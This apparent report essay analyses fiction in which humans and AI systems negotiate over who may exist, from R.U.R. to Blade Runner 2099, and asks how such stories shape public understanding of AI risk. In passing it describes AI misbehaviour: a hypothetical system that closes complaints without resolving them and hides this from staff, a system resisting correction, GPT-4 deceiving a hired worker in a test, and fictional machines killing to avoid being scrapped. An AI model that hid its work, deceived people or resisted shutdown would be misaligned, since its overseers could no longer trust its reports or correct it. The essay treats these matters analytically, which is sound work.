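# Stories in which humans and AI systems negotiate over who may exist, and their effect on public understanding of AI risk

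## What are these stories, and what does "AI risk" mean?

"The Measure of a Man" is a 1989 episode of the American television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* about a legal hearing over Data, an android who serves as a starship officer. A scientist named Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign, but Maddox says he is the fleet's property and has no right to. Picard, Data's captain, represents him at the hearing, and the judge, Louvois, compels Riker, a fellow officer, to represent Maddox. Riker argues that Data is only a machine and switches him off in front of the court to demonstrate it. Picard then takes up Maddox's own three criteria for sentience (intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness) and asks how to measure the third, which nobody present can answer. Louvois rules that Data may choose whether to undergo the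 procedure, and he declines.

According to WikiTrek's page on *The Measure of a Man*, Louvois accepts that Data is a machine but denies that he is property. She does not decide whether he is conscious, and says of the soul, "I don't know that he has. I don't know that I have!" StarTrek.com's anniversary article on the episode says that Melinda Snodgrass, who wrote the script, was a former attorney with no earlier television credit. Her legal background may explain why the ruling is so narrow.

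The hearing involves two disputes. The first is about Data himself. Maddox promises to restore him afterwards with his memories intact, but Data suspects he would keep the facts and lose the feel of the experiences. The second is about future androids. Guinan, a friend whom Picard consults during a recess, remarks that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work (quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*). Picard takes up her point in court and asks how humanity would treat a whole race of its own making, as Tor.com's *Star Trek: The Next Generation* rewatch (2011) recounts.

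A "negotiation story" here means a work like this one, in which humans and AI systems argue or bargain over which of them, or which kinds of mind, may exist. The definition deliberately allows for different balances of power. Data pleads before a human judge and has little to trade, while in other works each side can destroy the other and the talks are closer to a peace conference. Lucas Introna points out in *The 'measure of man' and the ethos of hospitality* that the moral reasoning about Data remains anthropocentric. Humans convene the court and choose the criteria, and Data's prospects depend on how well he meets them.

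An uprising story is one in which machines turn on humans by force, with little or no bargaining. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model, although Shelley's creature is biological. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. Uprising stories often raise the same moral questions as negotiation stories. Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* compares *R.U.R.* and two later works with the history of slave revolts, and raises the possibility that an intelligent machine would be as justified in breaking free as a human slave. Since both kinds of story can share this grievance, the difference between them is whether the characters pursue it by bargaining or by force. A rough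 test is whether the plot would survive without the talking. "The Measure of a Man" would have no plot, while *The Terminator* would lose very little. Many works fall in between, and their label depends on whether talk or force settles who survives.

A scenario is a narrative of a possible future, written to inform a forecast or a decision. Its purpose distinguishes it from fiction, since either may contain a revolt or a treaty. Readers can fairly criticize a scenario because its third year is implausible, but the same objection to *Star Trek* would mostly miss the point. The two categories can overlap. According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large dangers, has been drawing up scenario maps of where different decisions could lead the technology, and intends to give them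 to artists to flesh out as stories.

### Hopes, fears and control

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, both then at Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works about intelligent machines for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
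| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life, a person becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes the loss of work |
| Gratification: machines meet people's desires, companionship included | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising | That power turns on its owners |

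Roughly, each pair describes one capability that people see as a hope while they feel in control of it and as a fear once they do not. A contributor to the Royal Society workshops analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and similarly found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI.

Negotiation stories belong primarily with dominance and uprising. They take place when control is in doubt but nobody has yet settled the matter by force. The other pairs often determine what is at stake. Maddox's plan, for example, offers the fleet much ease. A story in which machines ask what humans are still for draws on obsolescence, and one about whether a copied or rebuilt person is still the same person draws on inhumanity.

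But these stories fit Cave and Dihal's scheme only loosely. All eight of its entries describe what humans want or dread for themselves. In a negotiation story the AI also has something to lose, and the scheme has no entry for fears like Data's dread of being disassembled by Maddox.

The scheme has other limits. It covers Anglophone Western narratives, and *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, a response since published in *AI & Society*, offers a gendered reading of the same hopes and fears. The term "uprising" is also used broadly. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put the eight ideas to 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots*, their statement for uprising was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. The statement does not mention revolt, so a respondent who agreed with it could have been picturing a robot army, a lawful handover or a treaty,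 and it is impossible to tell which from the answers.

### Kinds of AI risk

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI. Lists of the possible causes differ mainly in how they group them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three: malicious use, malfunctions (which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability) and systemic risks. Four kinds of risk are enough for this report.

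Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an AI system. For example, someone with little training in biology might use a system to help design a dangerous pathogen. The harm happens because the system does what its user asks.

An accident is a failure at a task that everybody wanted done properly. For example, a hospital's software misplaces a decimal point and a patient receives ten times the right dose. Nobody intended the overdose, and the software had no purpose of its own.

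Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the system might become good at marking complaints as resolved without resolving them and at hiding this from the staff.

Harm from gradual social change builds up over years rather than in a single event. Employers, banks and ministries each hand a few more decisions to machines because the machines are cheaper, and eventually nobody is left who could take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on two such harms, to labour markets and to human autonomy.

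Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, overlaps with these risks. It could happen suddenly, if a misaligned system resists correction, or slowly, through a long series of delegations that each seem reasonable.

A story about a dispute over who may exist can represent misalignment more directly than it can other AI risks. Its plot needs two parties who want incompatible things, and a misaligned system is at least pursuing something its makers did not want. But the machine in the story can usually also recognize what it wants, say so, and make an offer, none of which misalignment requires. A system that hides customer complaints, for example, could be misaligned without any of these abilities.

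The other kinds of AI risk fit these stories less well. In misuse, the conflict is among humans, and the AI system is a tool. An accident involves no conflict. Gradual change leaves some people worse off, but they have no opponent to confront and nowhere to argue their case. A writer can present the last stage of gradual change as a negotiation, but the story then leaves out how everyone got there.

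This complaint matters more because the risks are probably not independent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI (future AI agents with general intelligence) poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. Many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly make misuse worse, according to the paper, though it holds that approaches without this problem are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what people want will also do what malicious people want. A plot in which humanity negotiates with machines has trouble showing this tradeoff because it treats humanity as a single party with a single interest.

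*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, lists misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and critical systems as the areas where risk is already more pronounced. Incident records capture fraud and outages much more easily than slow social change, so this is weak evidence about which risk will turn out to be largest. It does suggest that people who think of AI risk as a contest over survival would overlook much of the present harm.

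By this definition, Data's hearing is hardly about AI risk, because he endangers nobody and is the one who might be harmed. The court has to consider his moral standing (whether others owe him consideration for his own sake) and his legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties in law). Negotiation stories can combine AI risk with the question of what people might owe to machines. One viewer of such a film could reasonably come away more afraid of AI systems, and another viewer of the same film more inclined to protect them.

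### How a story might affect a public

Researchers have proposed several routes from a story to a belief. Three of them matter here.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that when the group began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. A reader who saw that picture first would be inclined to read even an article entirely about misuse as one about killer robots.

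Stories can also shape how people describe an experiment. Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) discusses an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could not solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep robots out. Harari said it went to an online job site, asked a human worker to solve the puzzle, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker grew suspicious. Gefter examines the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, and calls the story "wildly misleading". Harari said that researchers set the test but did not mention them again, so GPT-4 comes across as a character who plans to trick the worker.

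Cultivation is the effect of long exposure. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in the 1970s that people's picture of the world can come to reflect what television as a whole habitually portrays. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres, so that a regular viewer of science fiction would gradually absorb the genre's assumptions about machines, even if no single film had much effect. The evidence usually comes from surveys that compare heavy and light viewers. Its weakness is that people who already find robots interesting may well choose to watch more films about them. A grim portrayal also doesn't have to produce fear. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, generated enthusiasm for developing the technology.

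Transportation is deep mental and emotional absorption in a plot. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed the idea around 2000. A transported viewer argues back less, which should make whatever the story implies more persuasive. Someone who has spent forty minutes hoping that Data will win is poorly placed to weigh Riker's argument, even though it has some merit. Absorption is also enjoyable, so it may lead people to watch more of the same genre, which would increase cultivation.

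These accounts lead to different predictions, which helps in interpreting the evidence. If framing is at work, changing the wording or picture of a news item should shift people's answers immediately. Cultivation should produce differences, built up over years, between people with different viewing habits. If transportation matters, people who watch the same film should answer differently depending on how absorbed they were.

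All three describe what happens to individual readers and viewers. A sociotechnical imaginary, a term from the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff, is a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, its institutions uphold, and its members expect science and technology to help bring about. Cave and Dihal also consider effects on society, arguing that perceptions of AI, even ones quite detached from the real technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. A survey of 300 works can show which hopes and fears are in circulation, but showing that the stories influenced voters, officials or engineers requires evidence about those people.

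## How do novels, plays, films and serials stage the dispute?

Works as different as a Victorian satire and a video game can be compared on four questions: who is allowed to speak, what earns a right to exist, what each side can offer or threaten, and what enforces the outcome. In "The Measure of a Man", Data's captain speaks for him, and Data wins because the judge rules that he is not property. He has little to trade, but he can rely on the fleet to obey its own court, whereas few machines in the other works have a court they can rely on.

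### Deciding without the machines

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a traveller who finds a country with almost no complicated machinery. An antiquary gives him the Book of the Machines, the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy most of their inventions about five hundred years earlier.

The argument starts from evolution. An observer of the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have denied that anything conscious could come of it, and would have been wrong. So the dullness of present machines does not guarantee that later ones will lack consciousness. Either actions that look mechanical, such as a potato sending its shoots towards a cellar window, already involve some consciousness, in which case the higher machines have the germs of it too, or conscious humans descend from things that had none, in which case machines could have conscious descendants.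 The argument's final step is that machines do breed, with humans as the go-betweens, much as bees are for clover.

He admits that no existing machine frightens him, but he fears how fast machines are changing and wants people to destroy the advanced ones while they still can. His case doesn't require any machine to have done anything wrong.

A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs. He describes an umbrella as an organ people put on against the rain, and a pocket-book as the place where a man keeps his memory. If he is right, machines are not our rivals, and destroying them would be an amputation. But he worries that an easier life might leave the human body rudimentary. In his preface, Butler traces this part of the novel to a newspaper article he wrote soon after an earlier, more alarmed one. He adds that it led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, so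 he took the losing side of the argument seriously.

The alarmist wins, and the Erewhonians agree to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, so a machine's right to exist depends on when it was invented. They settle on that figure after several years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen use. This is the only bargaining in the dispute, and all of it is between humans.

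A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" follows and reportedly halves the population. The anti-machinists invent several new weapons to win, then wreck the complicated machines, burn the books on mechanics and wipe out their opponents. By the time the traveller arrives, feelings have cooled enough for scholars to collect fragments of the machines for museums.

### Selling a secret

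In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, the robots can speak and have a reason to negotiate. An island factory makes these artificial people of flesh and bone and sells them as workers and soldiers. They wear out after about twenty years and cannot have children, and the only instructions for making more are in the manuscript of their inventor, Rossum.

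When the robots revolt, the factory's managers are cheerful at first. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects to sail away with the manuscript and dictate terms within a month, and a colleague calls it their "trump card". Afterwards, Domin plans to build a factory in every country, make robots of different colours and languages, and encourage them to hate one another. His wife Helena, who knows nothing of these plans, has burned both copies of the manuscript that same morning. Human births have stopped, and she blames the robots and hopes to close the factory.

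In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots have surrounded the house when the business manager, Busman, proposes a trade, "something for something". The humans on the island will get safe passage on a ship, and the robots will get the factory and the secret of making robots. The robots need that secret. A year later, without it, they report eight million deaths and expect to be extinct within twenty years. But Busman also suggests that, once at sea, the humans turn the ship's guns on the factory and destroy the secret. Domin insists on an honest sale.

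Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. If the ship leaves first, the humans can shell the factory, and if the manuscript changes hands first, the robots have little reason to let the ship go. Domin's honour might have solved the first problem if the robots had believed in it.

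They never get the chance, because Domin goes to fetch the manuscript and finds it gone. Busman instead runs out to the robots with half a billion in banknotes and cheques, touches a railing that his colleagues have electrified, and dies.

The positions reverse in the epilogue. The robots have killed everyone except Alquist, the builder, whom their leader Radius spared because "He works with his hands like the Robots." Now they need him to rediscover the formula. They threaten to kill him, then offer him anything he asks for, even the earth. Both sides are willing to give nearly anything, but Alquist does not have the formula, and the robots cannot give him the other human beings he wants because none are left.

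In *R.U.R.*, the robots and Alquist use incompatible tests of who deserves to live. The robots' test is whether someone works. At the end of the play, Alquist threatens to dissect one of two young robots, Primus and a second Helena. When each offers to die in the other's place, he lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

English readers have known a softened version of the play. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, Selver merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending, while a translation from the 1990s includes a chilling last speech by a robot named Damon. The university's other page, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, says that Damon offers himself for dissection and, screaming on the table, orders Alquist to continue. In the 1923 text, Radius takes Damon's place, and Alquist loses his nerve before doing anything to him.

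### Asking for recognition

Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) tells a story similar to Data's hearing, but over two centuries. Andrew, a household robot, turns out to be a gifted woodcarver, and his owners let him keep part of the money from his carvings. He offers this money to buy his freedom, and a court frees him on the ground that he understands what freedom is and wants it.

Freedom protects Andrew very little. Two strangers order him to take himself apart for their amusement, and his built-in obedience would make him do it if a member of the family didn't arrive in time. The family's lawyers then campaign for a law against such orders. Andrew later moves into a body that looks human and designs artificial organs that humans buy for themselves, so humans also become more like robots.

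In the end, the legislators object to Andrew's brain because it will last indefinitely, and people will not accept an immortal as one of them. Andrew arranges an operation that will make his brain run down within about a year. The World President signs the act declaring him human on his two-hundredth birthday, when he is close to death.

Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", has plenty to offer, including money, inventions and patience. He cannot threaten anyone, because the First Law of Robotics, which manufacturers build into every robot, prevents him from harming a human. The legislators have to overcome their distaste to recognize him as human, but they never have to wonder whether he will turn on them once he has what he wants.

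In "The Second Renaissance" (2003), the petitioners are strong and the humans are frightened. This two-part animated short from *The Animatrix*, a companion collection to the *Matrix* films, explains how the films' war between humans and machines began. A domestic robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who intended to scrap it, and testifies that it did not want to die. The prosecution argues that owners have the right to destroy their property, and the court condemns the robot. Humans begin to destroy robots in large numbers, and the surviving robots found a country, 01, whose industry soon outcompetes everyone else's.

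Ambassadors from the machine nation 01 go to the United Nations with a plan for stable relations and a request for membership. The delegates refuse, and humans later attack 01. They black out the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, but still lose. A machine envoy then returns to the same assembly to receive their surrender, demands that they hand over their bodies, and blows up the building with everyone in it. The machines go on to farm humans for energy and keep their minds inside a simulation, the Matrix. The machines' first offer was far better for humanity than the final terms, but the short doesn't explain what would have kept 01 to a treaty as it grew stronger.

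Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Mercy* (2015), the last novel of a trilogy, answers the question of enforcement more cleverly. Its narrator, Breq, is the surviving fragment of a warship's mind, in a human body. The ruler of her empire, Anaander Mianaai, occupies thousands of bodies, is at war with herself, and can override the minds of ships and stations. Breq cannot defeat her, but humans have a treaty with the Presger, aliens who once tore human ships apart for pleasure and could do so again. The treaty protects species that the Presger count as "Significant".

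Breq tells the Presger's translator that AIs are a Significant species in their own right, separate from humans. If she is right, Anaander's treatment of them may break the treaty, and humanity could lose its protection. The translator agrees only that a conclave will have to consider the claim, but that is enough to deter Anaander, who cannot risk the conclave accepting it.

Andrew gradually removes every difference between himself and a human, whereas Breq's case depends on AIs not being human. She gives up much less than he does, but her approach works only because someone more frightening than the emperor is present.

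### Truces and deciding votes

The peace deal in *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) also depends on a threat to both sides. The machines are about to destroy Zion, the last free human city. Inside the Matrix, a rogue program called Smith has copied himself over nearly everyone and will soon reach the machines' own world. Neo, the human hero, walks into the machine city unarmed, tells its rulers that he can stop Smith and they cannot, and offers to do so in return for peace. They call off the attack, Neo lets Smith absorb him, and the machines use the connection to delete every copy. Neo appears to die in the process.

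Near the end of *The Matrix Revolutions*, when the humans have no leverage left, the Oracle, a program sympathetic to them, asks the Architect, who designed the Matrix, what will happen to people who want to leave it. He promises to free them. When she asks for his word, he replies, "What do you think I am? Human?" Nothing else enforces the agreement, so the peace depends on the idea that machines keep their promises, whereas the managers in *R.U.R.* doubted that even their own side would keep its promise.

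In BioWare's video game *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the player helps decide who may exist. The quarians built the geth, a network of software minds in robot bodies, as labourers. When the geth began to ask whether they had souls, the quarians tried to shut them all down, lost the war that followed, and spent about three centuries as exiles in a fleet. As the game begins its account of the conflict, the quarians are attacking to retake their home planet. To survive, the geth have accepted help from the Reapers, ancient machines that periodically destroy advanced civilizations.

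The player's character, Commander Shepard, has to decide whether a geth called Legion may upload Reaper code that would make each geth a full individual. If Shepard allows it while the quarians keep firing, the geth wipe out the quarian fleet, and if Shepard prevents it, the quarians wipe out the geth. A player with enough reputation and the right record of earlier choices, some made in the previous game, can persuade the quarians to cease fire, so that both peoples survive.

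This is an odd negotiation because both peoples have spokespeople, but the outcome is decided by Shepard, an outsider who wants both fleets for the larger war. Peace is also a reward for diligent play, so a player who skipped the wrong side quest may have to let one people die. The game's ending can undo the peace. An ancient AI tells Shepard that synthetic life will always come into conflict with organic life, and one of the solutions it offers, destroying the Reapers, also kills the geth.

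### Separation and neglect

Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) takes place centuries after a successful settlement between humans and robots. Robots in the factories of a moon called Panga became conscious and stopped working. The humans invited them to join society as free citizens. The robots thanked them but declined, because they had known only things people had designed and wanted to see the wilderness. Under the Parting Promise, humans agreed to leave the robots alone unless the robots initiated contact. Humans also gave up about half the land to wilderness.

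Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* begins its plot when a robot named Mosscap walks out of the forest to ask what humans need. Dex, a monk who serves tea and listens to people's troubles, becomes its guide to the human world and is embarrassed not to have a good answer. Nobody enforces the humans' promise to leave the robots alone. It lasts because neither side wants anything the other has, and because Panga's people had already decided to give up their factories. A skeptic could fairly say that Chambers makes the conflict look easy to resolve by removing its causes. Still, the humans let the robots go without first demanding proof that they were conscious or safe, which is an unusual order of events.

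Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) is a useful contrast because it falls outside the definition of a negotiation story. A company called Blue Gamma sells digients, software creatures that live in a virtual world and need years of care to mature. When the company fails, a few owners keep their digients running, among them Ana, a former zookeeper who trained them, and her colleague Derek. Users later leave the virtual world for another platform, leaving the digients isolated on an empty private copy of the old one. They need an expensive conversion before they can run on the new platform.

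Nobody wants the digients dead, but potential investors find them too slow, childish and needy to be worth the price. The only serious offer comes from a company that would pay for the conversion in exchange for the right to sell copies of them as sexual partners. One of Derek's digients is willing, and Derek has to decide whether a mind of that age can consent. He eventually agrees to the sale, partly to keep Ana from accepting a job that would require her to take a drug that induces affection.

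The characters in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* haggle over licences and salaries, not over who may exist. The digients, its artificial beings, can express preferences and even talk about becoming legal corporations, but they have no opponent who could concede anything. If the money runs out, they will probably be suspended indefinitely because no one gets round to restarting them. This danger would be hard to film as a confrontation, since it comes from an obsolete platform and a lack of customers.

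### What a series does to a settlement

A film or novel can end when the parties reach an agreement. In a series, a settlement would end the conflict that supplies the plots, so writers who want another season generally need the deal to fail or to produce a new dispute.

*Battlestar Galactica*, a 2003 miniseries followed by four seasons from 2004 to 2009, begins with a failed settlement. Humans built the Cylons as servants, fought a war against them and signed an armistice. Every year a human officer travels to a remote space station to meet Cylon envoys, but for forty years none has come. In the opening scene, the Cylons arrive and destroy the station. They then attack the human worlds with nuclear weapons, and about fifty thousand survivors flee in a convoy of ships.

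Over the next four seasons nearly every arrangement between the two peoples breaks down. The Cylons try to govern a human settlement, supposedly for its own good, and the occupation leads to bombings and reprisals. Later the Cylons split, and a rebel faction allies with the humans against the rest. Part of the human fleet mutinies over the alliance.

In the finale of *Battlestar Galactica*, the hostile Cylons agree to stop pursuing the humans in exchange for the lost technology that lets a dead Cylon wake up in a new body. Five Cylons must share their memories to send it. As they do, one of them learns that another murdered his wife, and he strangles the murderer. This stops the transfer, and the shooting resumes.

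Battlestar Galactica depended on the conflict between humans and Cylons, so it could reach a real settlement only at its end. The survivors and their Cylon allies settle on a new planet and free the Centurions, the mechanical soldiers, giving them a ship of their own. Even then, the last scene jumps to a present-day city with robots in shop windows and asks whether the conflict will happen again.

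If cultivation theory is right about long exposure, a faithful viewer of such a series would come to believe that agreements with machines do not last. That belief would come as much from the needs of television as from any view about machines. The same viewer also spends dozens of hours with individual Cylons who marry, grieve and change sides, which few films have time for. The plot alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

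Film franchises can take years to show what follows a settlement. *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) reveals that Neo's truce with the machines led to an energy shortage and then to a war among them, and that some machines now live alongside humans.

*Blade Runner 2099* (November 2026) reverses the roles of the two films it continues. In those films, humans manufacture replicants, bioengineered people, as labour and send police called blade runners to kill those that escape. In the series, the replicants have won. They are now the blade runners and hunt humans who resist, according to TheWrap's *'Blade Runner 2099' Review*. Humans who remain on Earth do menial jobs, and SlashFilm's *Blade Runner 2099 Review* describes Mexico City as the last place where they are truly free.

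Silka Luisa, who ran *Blade Runner 2099*, chose to skip the war. She says in the Los Angeles Times' *In 'Blade Runner 2099,' Michelle Yeoh and Hunter Schafer find connection* (2026) that she wanted to know "what would they do with winning" and what would happen to the losers. One subplot hints at a human rebellion that never arrives. In an interview quoted in Bleeding Cool's *Blade Runner 2099 Showrunner on Human-Replicant Future Post-Finale*, Luisa says the misdirection was deliberate, because "It's not a revolution story" and replicant rule is the status quo. So nobody negotiates on behalf of humanity. Cora, a human, passes as a replicant to get by and becomes the partner of Olwen, a replicant blade runner near the end of her built-in lifespan.

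Julius, one of the two original replicants, has no expiry date and wants to remake the others like himself, whether they want it or not. The method is stored in a memory that belonged to the replicants' inventor. According to The Cinemaholic's *Blade Runner 2099 Ending Explained*, when Olwen holds him at gunpoint at the climax, Julius bargains for his life by crushing the orb that holds the memory and telling her that he alone knows what was in it, so she can live only if he does. She shoots him anyway, because he is a danger to Cora. After his death, his partner Clotilde reveals that she knows the process too, as the Los Angeles Times recounts.

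This resembles the burned manuscript in *R.U.R.*, which also has a character named Helena, whether by homage or accident. Here Helena is the other original replicant, who had kept the secret from him. Čapek's Helena doesn't know that she is destroying her own side's bargaining chip, whereas Julius destroys his record deliberately, to make himself seem irreplaceable. His bluff can't work because Olwen doesn't value her own survival above everything else.

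Luisa designed the story to be complete in eight episodes but left the ending open. A hand emerges from a rebirth pod. The Los Angeles Times doesn't identify whose it is, while Bleeding Cool states as fact that Olwen receives a new body. GamesRadar+'s *Blade Runner 2099 creator says the show has an open ending* adds that a man named Ray recovers Julius's corpse, which might allow every replicant to become immortal. Ray works for the secretly revived company that first made replicants, according to TVLine's *Blade Runner 2099 Finale Recap*.

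Luisa's explanation is that both films end ambiguously and that arguing about them is part of the pleasure. But commercial pressure remains. tutto.tv's *Blade Runner 2099* (2026) reports that she has ruled out a second season, while the executive producer Andrew Kosove says one could happen if fans demand it strongly enough. The need for more episodes is therefore one reason these disputes stay unsettled, and franchise conventions are another.

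### Who deserves to exist?

In most of these works the stronger party sets the test, and passing it is seldom enough. Andrew meets each requirement and then faces another. The machines of 01 behave like a model trading nation, but humans blockade them anyway. When a settlement does hold, it is usually because one party needs something or fears a third party. *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* is the main exception. "The Bicentennial Man" is a partial one, since a legislature keeps its word to Andrew, who could not have forced it to.

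The works also tend to show humanity divided, even when the plot calls for a single human side. Domin and Busman disagree about cheating, the Erewhonians fight a civil war, and the fleet in *Battlestar Galactica* mutinies over its allies. In several works, the human quarrel decides the outcome before the machines can influence it.

These stories disagree most sharply about mortality. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", the robot Andrew is accepted as human only after an operation that makes him mortal. A rebel Cylon leader in *Battlestar Galactica* makes a similar case when she tells the human government that a life must end to have meaning, and her faction helps to destroy the technology that resurrects them. In *Blade Runner 2099*, early death is an injury that manufacturers inflicted on their workers, and suffering it makes nobody more deserving. That view seems better, because Andrew's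 mind is the same after the operation and the only change is that humans no longer envy him. This may well explain why they accept him, but it is a poor reason to say he didn't deserve acceptance before.

Other works base the claim to live on character. Love and self-sacrifice persuade Alquist, and Luisa told the Los Angeles Times that Olwen and Cora both lack empathy at the start and discover it by the end. By this standard, a selfish or solitary mind would have a weaker claim to live, a rule people don't normally apply to one another. Cora offers a less demanding test after learning that her adoptive mother was a replicant. TVLine quotes her as saying, "If we couldn't tell the difference, then there isn't one." But her test doesn't help a mind like Breq's or a geth's, because anyone can tell it apart from a human's.

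Chambers rejects the idea that anyone must earn the right to exist. Mosscap tells Dex, who is miserable without a purpose, that nobody needs a reason to be alive and that it is enough to exist and enjoy the world. Ana, in Chiang's novella, would probably agree, but she still has to find the money for the conversion. Even a right that nobody has to earn can be expensive to honour, and Chiang gives that expense more attention than these other writers do.

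| Work | Who may speak | What earns a right to exist | What each side can offer or threaten | What enforces the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Humans only | Being an old enough invention | Machines have nothing to bargain with; human factions threaten each other | Civil war, then the destruction of machines and books |
| *R.U.R.* | Humans and robots, too late | Manual work, for the robots; love and self-sacrifice, for Alquist | The secret of making robots, against the humans' lives | Nothing; the secret is ash before the sale |
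| "The Bicentennial Man" | Andrew, with human lawyers and allies | Understanding freedom, then mortality | Inventions, money and finally his life; no threats | Human courts and legislation |
| "The Second Renaissance" | Machine ambassadors, whom the delegates turn away | Nothing the machines do is enough | Trade and peace, then war | Military victory |
| *The Matrix Revolutions* | Neo, for the humans; the machines' rulers | Being needed against Smith | Smith's defeat, against an end to the attack on Zion | The machines' word |
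| *Mass Effect 3* | Both peoples, with the player deciding | The player's judgment | Fleets for the larger war; extermination | The player's choice and earlier record |
| *Ancillary Mercy* | Breq, before an alien translator | Significance as a separate species | The possible loss of the treaty's protection | Fear of the Presger |
| *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* | Humans and robots | Nothing; no one has to earn it | Citizenship, which the robots decline; land and solitude | A promise that neither side wants to break |
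| "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" | Owners and companies; digients, a little | In practice, someone's willingness to pay | Labour, affection and licences to copy | Money and the owners' persistence |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Leaders and factions on both sides | Disputed; mortality, for the rebel Cylons | Resurrection technology, alliance, annihilation | Very little until the finale, then separation |
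| *Blade Runner 2099* | Replicants; humans by passing as them | Being a replicant, in law; empathy, for the two leads | A longer life, which Olwen gives up | Replicant police |

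## How do writers close to AI research tell the story?

People who work on AI risk, or follow the research closely, write fiction because they want readers to form accurate expectations about real systems, whereas television writers need the conflict with the machines to continue. A good plot can easily leave readers with a false idea of the technology, which Čapek and Asimov didn't have to worry about much.

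### Fables and genies

*AI Fables*, a 2023 forum post by a fiction writer who worries about AI, argues for using stories to explain AI risk. People are used to predicting other people, so they tend to imagine an AI system as a sort of person. Telling them that AI systems may think in alien ways does little to change this, but a story can show characters dealing with an alien mind. The writer is "allergic to propaganda" and wants stories to teach smaller ideas that readers can reason with, rather than simply announce that AI is dangerous. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources, because those help with nearly any goal. Another is that AI systems might really have rights, but granting them rights by mistake could make them harder to control.

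Damon Sasi, who helped develop the post, adds a more personal reason in the comments. He would like a story about someone who faces a threat to the whole world but spends most days among people who aren't concerned about it, because that is what working on such threats is like.

The easiest lesson to dramatize is the old one about a genie who takes a wish too literally. One commenter posts a scene from a serial novel, *Soul Bound*, in which a singer asks a spiteful genie for a tasty sausage and sees a vision of herself with the sausage through her head. After several more disasters, she tells him to read her mind and serve sausages the way she would most approve of, which works. Another genie is kind and much more powerful, but he grants a single wish for all of humanity, and nobody can stop him afterwards. She asks him to maximize human happiness and sees crowded cages of blissful people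 on drug drips.

In the genie story, the system pursues the goal that people gave it, but the goal was wrong. Researchers call this outer misalignment. A commenter who has written such stories himself thinks they now mislead readers. He wrote his before deep learning took over the field, when it seemed possible that humans would control an AI system's preferences. Developers now adjust a neural network until it behaves well in training, and he thinks they have no way to give it goals that will last as it becomes smarter. He therefore thinks the genie story prepares readers for a situation nobody knows how to reach. Someone replies that the story is still useful because getting the wish right still matters and people may yet learn to give such systems specific orders.

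The complaint seems right about the lesson readers take away, since a genie plot suggests that the cure is better wording. Even a perfectly worded wish would not help against inner misalignment, in which training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its developers specified. *AI Fables* calls for a fable about that problem, which is harder to write because no foolish wish starts the plot.

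### Two web serials

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years, serialised "Three Worlds Collide" on a blog in 2009. Its antagonists are aliens, and the dispute is over whether each species' way of life may continue.

A human starship meets the Babyeaters, who have many children and eat most of them. The children are conscious and die slowly. The practice goes back to the species' evolution and has become so central to its morality that the Babyeaters' word for "good" means roughly "eating children". They urge the humans to adopt the practice. The crew begins to discuss whether humanity should stop them by force.

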